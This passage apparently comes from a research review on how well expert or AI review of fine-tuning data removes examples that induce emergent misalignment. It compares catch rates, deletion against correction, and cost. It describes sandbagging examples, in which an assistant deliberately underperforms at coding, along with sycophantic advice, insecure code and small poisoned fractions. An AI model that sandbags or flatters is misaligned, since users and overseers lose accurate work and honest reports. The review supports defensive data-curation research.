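Chen and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could help an AI classifier pick out individual bad examples. They mixed 500 sound answers with 250 examples of sycophantic business advice and 250 of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In the sandbagging examples, the assistant plays down its coding skills and gives shallow solutions.

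Without the forecasts, the classifier caught only 2% of the sandbagging examples. Its instructions had mentioned signs such as overconfidence and made-up claims, which fit sycophancy much better than sandbagging. With neutral instructions it caught 9%, and with the forecasts and their reasoning it still caught only 21%. Telling the classifier what to look for helped, as it had helped human programmers.

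The unaided classifier did far better on the sycophantic advice. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.66 for the whole mixture. Because it caught so little of the sandbagging, it could have reached that score only by flagging at least about 95% of the sycophantic examples and at most about 5% of the good ones. It must therefore have flagged roughly a quarter of the mixture, easily enough to reject the dataset. If the developer had deleted only the flagged examples, about a third of the remaining data would have been bad, almost all of it sandbagging. If the dataset had contained only sandbagging, a 2% flag rate would have made it look clean.

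Filtering had mixed effects on the models trained afterwards. The researchers used the forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On GPT-4.1, this lowered the average increase in misaligned choices from 1.28 percentage points to 1.17, but deleting 244 examples at random lowered it to 0.73. On the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, filtering lowered the increase from 2.05 points to 0.92, while random deletion raised it to 4.08. In longer test conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering made no clear difference compared with leaving the data alone. UltraChat probably contained little worth removing. When the researchers replaced a tenth of it with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the increase in misaligned choices by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% on Nemotron-3 Super 120B.

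## How much misalignment-inducing data would expert review remove?

An expert who reads every example would probably catch about half of the bad ones in the middle range. This estimate comes from other tasks, because nobody seems to have published a test of how many bad examples experts catch in data that causes emergent misalignment. Removing half the bad examples may reduce misalignment by much less than half, since in one experiment deleting half of the bad medical answers hardly changed the model's behaviour.

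### The closest thing to a direct test

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about code, finance, health and law. They report that three experts labeled the examples as correct, obviously incorrect or subtly incorrect, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people) of 0.86. If the three labels were equally common, two experts would have agreed on about 91% of examples. If their mistakes were also unrelated and evenly spread, each expert would have been right about 95% of the time.

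That would be better than almost any human result in the experiments on raters, programmers and doctors, but it is weak evidence. The paper does not explain what the experts saw or how long they took, and its limitations section attributes the correctness labels to OpenAI. If the experts were confirming labels they could already see, they would have agreed with one another even if they could not have found the errors on their own. The paper gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate.

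Askin and colleagues also read some misalignment-inducing data by hand, to check an automatic filter. They found that a strict threshold missed misaligned summaries that left out or played down important caveats. This shows that people can notice such omissions, but these readers knew what they were looking for and did not measure how many they overlooked. Chen and colleagues asked their AI classifier whether training on many examples like the one it was given would contribute to emergent misalignment. That would be a good question for human experts too, but nobody seems to have asked them.

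### Catch rates borrowed from other tasks

The table gives estimated catch rates for an expert who reads each example once, without an AI assistant.

| Data | Low | Central | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 20% | 45% | 80% | Java reviews by Braz and colleagues, snippet quiz by Oh and colleagues |
| Subtly wrong medical advice | 33% | 55% | 80% | Doctors editing AI replies (Biro and colleagues), doctors searching notes (Ben Abacha and colleagues) |
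| Risky financial advice | 30% | 60% | 90% | Mostly borrowed from medicine |

For code, the biggest difference comes from whether reviewers are told to think about security. The low figure assumes they aren't, since no more than 21% of programmers without that instruction caught each of three of the four flaws. The central figure is close to the average for programmers who were looking for vulnerabilities. The high figure would require a dataset of mostly textbook flaws such as SQL injection, which 81% of reviewers found after a warning.

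For medicine, the low figure comes from doctors who were editing AI replies, and the high figure comes from the better of two doctors whose only job was to find errors. The central figure is halfway between the editing result and the two error-finding doctors' average, because reviewing training data partly resembles both tasks.

The range for finance is wider because nobody has measured expert review of financial data. Some experts might treat aggressive investment advice as a matter of taste, but much of it may be easy to spot. One model that Ouyang and colleagues trained mostly on *obviously* wrong financial answers told a student to put all their money in high-risk stocks and not to set up an emergency fund. That is similar to the advice in the risky-advice dataset.

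AI models can find these errors. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 risky financial answers with 6,000 ordinary chatbot conversations and had an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, score them all. The 6,000 highest-scoring examples included 97.3% of the risky answers. The topic may have helped, since few of the ordinary conversations would have been about finance.

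*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) provides a fairer comparison for medicine because its good and bad answers address the same questions. An AI judge rated how bad the advice was out of 100, giving the bad answers an average of 81.0 and the corrected versions 1.7. The text of the bad answers therefore contains the information an expert would need to reject them.

Review time is hard to adjust for because none of the experiments gave comparable reviewers the same errors with different amounts of time. Extra time doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. OpenAI's contractors missed many planted bugs despite spending about 50 minutes on each program. Results for an expert with three minutes per example would probably fall between the low and central figures.

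The estimates also assume that bad examples are common. Half of the clinical notes and all of the Java programs contained an error. If only 1% of examples were bad, reviewers might raise their threshold for flagging by 0.95 standard deviations, the shift that matched people's performance when they searched images for rare targets. The central estimates of the catch rate would then fall to about 14% for code, 20% for medicine and 24% for finance, and a false-alarm rate of 10% would fall to about 1%.

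The table does not adjust for the difference between planted and natural errors, because most of the evidence on human reviewers comes from planted errors. The bad answers in these datasets resemble planted errors, since a model was usually asked to write them.

### Data outside the middle range

An attentive reader should catch 90% to 95% of plainly harmful content, such as the poisoned recipes, if lapses are as common in reading as in simple visual searches.

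If the text shows no sign of the problem, the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate and review achieves nothing. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned models on two datasets of preferences without malicious content, one aesthetic and one scatological. The models' coherent responses were misaligned 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, similar to the 4.0% that another team reported for explicitly misaligned code. A reviewer might reject the scatological examples as distasteful, but would have no safety reason to reject the aesthetic ones. Gupta's team caution that these results could reflect a general weakening of safety training or of ability, rather than the mechanism behind emergent misalignment.

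*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studied synthetic records of AI agents using software tools. Removing the harmful actions from the records did not remove the misalignment that training on them caused, so a reviewer who found every harmful action in such data would still have left the model misaligned.

### What remains after deletion

A catch rate says how many bad examples a reviewer removes, but the effect on a model depends on the mixture that remains. As before, if *b* is the bad share, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

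bad share after review = *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

Dividing the surviving bad examples by the surviving good ones gives a simpler version:

odds after review = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*)].

Here the odds are the number of bad examples per good one, so they start at 1 if half the examples are bad. A reviewer with a 50% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.9, which leaves a dataset that is 36% bad. With an 80% catch rate, it would be 18% bad.

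The table applies the estimated catch rates to two datasets, with a false-alarm rate of 10% throughout. In each bracketed range, the first figure is based on the high catch rate and the second on the low one.

| Data | If 50% was bad before review | If 75% was bad before review |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38% (18–47%) | 65% (40–73%) |
| Subtly wrong medical advice | 33% (18–43%) | 60% (40–69%) |
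| Risky financial advice | 31% (10–44%) | 57% (25–70%) |

The assumed false-alarm rate may be too low for medicine, since the doctors who searched clinical notes wrongly flagged an estimated 22% to 28% of the sound ones. At a rate of 25%, the reviewer deletes more good examples, so the central estimate for the share of bad examples left in a medical dataset that started half bad rises from 33% to about 38%.

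The formula also gives the catch rate needed to reach a target. To bring a half-bad dataset down to 25% bad, a reviewer with a 10% false-alarm rate must catch 70% of the bad examples. To reach the same target from a dataset that is 75% bad, they must catch 90%. The insecure-code and wrong-advice datasets were all entirely or almost entirely bad, so deleting flagged examples could shrink them but could not appreciably lower the share of bad examples.

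### How small does the bad share have to be?

The 25% figure comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the proportion of correct and incorrect answers. Mild misalignment appeared when subtly wrong health advice made up 25% of the examples, whereas insecure code had to make up 75%.

By this measure, if half the examples in a medical dataset were bad, review by an expert with the central catch rate would not make it safe, because about 33% of the remaining examples would be bad. A code dataset with the same share of bad examples would need little review, because that share was already below the level that caused visible misalignment.

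Wang's team warn that 25% is not a lower bound, since earlier research on data poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions of bad data. They also used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into features, and identified a "toxic persona" feature that responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

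An exploratory post, *emergent misalignment evident in activations*, describes a similar gap in a smaller model. Training on 5% bad data shifted the model's internal activity 28% as far as training on wholly bad data did, but AI judges saw no change in its answers until at least half the data was bad. These internal changes are a warning sign and do not prove that a user would notice anything. To avoid them, a developer would need a very good reviewer, because even getting a half-bad dataset down to 5% requires catching about 95% of the bad examples.

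Ouyang's mixtures suggest a higher threshold for finance. They also used 6,000 examples and GPT-4o:

| Share of bad financial advice | "Evil" answers, obvious errors | "Evil" answers, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 50% or less | 0% | 0% |

The paper's code models gave no "evil" answers at any mixture. These results need some caution because a table among the health results repeats the finance figures, and the paper concludes that 10% to 25% bad data can make alignment much worse, which its finance table does not show. If the finance table is right, an expert with the low estimated catch rate would bring a finance dataset from 75% bad data down to 70%, where some misalignment would remain. An expert with the high estimated rate would bring it down to 25%, where the test would find none.

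A threshold from one experiment may not hold in another. Domingues and colleagues point out that the measured rate depends on the dataset, the model, the training method, the AI judge and the score that counts as misaligned.

How much misalignment appears also depends on the questions the model is asked. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chatbot answers. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was asked to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25.0% with 90% insecure code and 22.3% with 20%. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up 5% of the data.

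The results for GPT-4.1 were 43.3% and 31.2%, so lowering the share of bad data reduced misalignment, but less than proportionally. To cut that share from 90% to 20% by deleting examples, a reviewer would have to catch 97.5% of the bad ones. On these figures, doing so would reduce GPT-4o's misalignment on code-like prompts by less than three percentage points.

A smaller share of bad examples can even do more harm. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that, in some experiments, adding clean examples to a fixed set of bad ones strengthened the effect of the bad ones. The 25% figure is therefore useful for comparison, but developers should not treat it as a safety limit.

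### Which bad examples get through

Rosser and Lee's experiment shows more directly what happens when a filter removes some of the bad data. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B on their mixture of 12,000 financial examples, half of them bad, then tried several methods, none using human reviewers, to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

| How they chose what to delete | Bad examples deleted | Bad share left | Misaligned answers |
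|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 50% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 13.9% |
| Estimated influence on the model (EK-FAC) | 71% | 29% | 12.2% |
| Changes in the model's activity | 68% | 32% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on the model's activity | 76% | 24% | 2.7% |
| AI judge reading the text | 97% | 3% | 0% |

A financial expert with the central catch rate would leave a bad share of about 31%, close to what two of these methods left, so the expert might cut misaligned answers from about 19% to between 6% and 12%. The reduction could be smaller, because the expert would delete only about 4,200 examples. Deleting 6,000 at random lowered misalignment without changing the bad share, so part of the benefit in the table seems to come from training on less data.

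The EK-FAC method deleted slightly more bad examples than the method based on changes in activity but left twice as much misalignment. Chance could explain some of that gap. The bad examples EK-FAC missed may also have done more damage than those the other method missed. If so, the catch rate would be a poor predictor of how much review reduces misalignment.

Bad examples can differ greatly in how much misalignment they induce. When Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 5% of a dataset made up entirely of bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers up to 60% of the time with one selection and only 20% with another. They also ranked the data by estimated influence and trained on a tenth at a time. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the least influential.

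It is hard to say whether reviewers would miss the influential examples. Paulo's team had an AI judge rate examples for qualities such as subtlety, potential harm and how vulnerable the user was. Influential examples tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident. Reviewers should be more likely to catch a clearly wrong answer, but they are less likely to find errors in confident writing, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. The rated qualities correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting examples by them changed misalignment less than selecting by estimated influence.

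There is some evidence that the worst-looking examples contribute more to misalignment. In Epifano's medical experiment, correcting the answers that an AI judge considered most harmful reduced misalignment by 3.5 points more than correcting the same number of bad answers at random. With financial advice, targeting the worst answers made no measurable difference. A reviewer who catches the worst answers first may therefore reduce misalignment by more than we would expect from the catch rate, but probably not by much.

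Training reviewers to look for influential examples would be difficult because different examples are influential for different models. The correlation between most models' influence scores was between 0.3 and 0.6 for car-maintenance advice, and it was sometimes negative for career and education advice, but two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Treating every bad example as equally important is a reasonable approximation for a reviewer who sees only the text, though it can be badly wrong for a particular model.

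### Correcting bad answers instead of deleting them

Epifano also tested whether a developer should delete bad answers or replace them. The training data contained 6,849 bad medical answers and the same number of ordinary chatbot conversations. Epifano selected some of the bad answers at random, then either deleted them or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions, written by an AI model. Epifano did three training runs of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version of the data.

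With the data untouched, the model gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Deletion barely reduced this, while correction did much better:

| Share of bad answers treated | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The gap at 10% could be due to chance, but the larger gaps are unlikely to be. When a quarter of the bad answers were corrected or deleted, correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points on a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and by 14.9 points with risky financial advice.

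An expert with the central catch rate would remove about half of the bad medical answers. Deleting half lowered misalignment by only 2.2 points, a smaller benefit than Rosser and Lee's results suggest. One reason may be that Epifano kept the number of training steps constant, so the model saw about a third of the remaining examples a second time. The models and training methods also differed, so it would be unwise to treat either result as typical.

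Correcting bad examples also lowers the bad share more than deleting them does, because deletion shrinks the dataset while correction adds good examples in their place. If every replacement is sound, the bad share after review is *b*(1 − *c*), and false alarms don't affect it. A reviewer can then reduce the bad share from 50% to 25% by catching 50% of the bad examples, instead of the 70% needed with deletion. For a dataset that is 75% bad, the required catch rate falls from 90% to 67%. A wholly bad dataset can also reach 25% if the reviewer catches 75% of the examples.

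Correcting half the bad answers cut the bad share of Epifano's training data to exactly 25%, but the model was still misaligned 14.1% of the time. Wang's team saw only mild misalignment at the same share, which is another reason not to assume that one model's threshold applies to another.

Reviewers can also flag more examples with less loss if flagged examples are corrected rather than deleted. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 who flags half of all good examples would catch 93% of the bad ones. Deleting the flagged examples would turn a half-bad dataset into one that is about 12% bad, and would discard half of the good examples. Correcting them would leave the dataset about 3% bad and the same size, and most of the unnecessary replacements would swap one good answer for another. A developer could even skip the review and have a model rewrite everything, but that only makes sense if the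 developer trusts the model more than the dataset.

The correct content seems to matter more than the rewriting. When Epifano had a model reword 10% of the bad answers but keep their claims, misalignment did not fall. The correct answers supplied with the original dataset worked about as well as the newly written ones. Adding 1,712 sound answers about topics such as bicycles and pets, without identifying or deleting any bad ones, lowered misalignment from 28.5% to 22.7%, a larger drop than deleting half of the bad answers achieved.

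Further training on good data can also reduce misalignment. Epifano briefly trained the misaligned models on 1,712 corrected medical answers, which reduced misalignment to 2.4%. The same number of ordinary chatbot conversations reduced it to 14.9%. Wang's team reduced misalignment to 0.1% in a model trained on insecure code, with only about 120 examples of secure code.

Both teams measured misalignment with general questions, so they may have missed misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found that after training on 10,000 good chatbot examples, a model trained on insecure code could behave well on the standard questions but still give misaligned answers to code-like prompts. Epifano acknowledges not testing for this, and the measured benefits of correcting data before training are uncertain for the same reason.

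### What a full review would cost

Even a quick review of 6,000 examples is a large job. The table assumes a 40-hour week and one reviewer per example.

| Time per example | Total time | One person working full time | Who worked at about this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 300 hours | 7.5 weeks | Wen's readers |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 hours | 25 weeks | Wen's programmers |
| 50 minutes | 5,000 hours | 125 weeks | OpenAI's contractors |

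At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, expert review would cost $30,000, $100,000 or $500,000. A second reviewer for every example would double the cost and usually find fewer new errors than the first, because people tend to miss the same ones.

The review time per removed example depends heavily on how much of the dataset is bad. If half the dataset is bad and the expert catches half of that, the review removes 1,500 bad examples, each taking 12 minutes of work at the fastest speed and 200 minutes at the slowest. If only 1% is bad and the catch rate falls to 20%, the review removes 12 bad examples, each taking 25 hours even at the fastest speed of three minutes per example reviewed.

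An AI judge is much cheaper. Epifano used one to score 13,698 examples for a few dollars. Experts could then review the examples it flagged and a sample of those it passed. To decide whether to reject the whole dataset, an expert could read a random sample of 100 examples, which would take only about 17 hours at ten minutes each.
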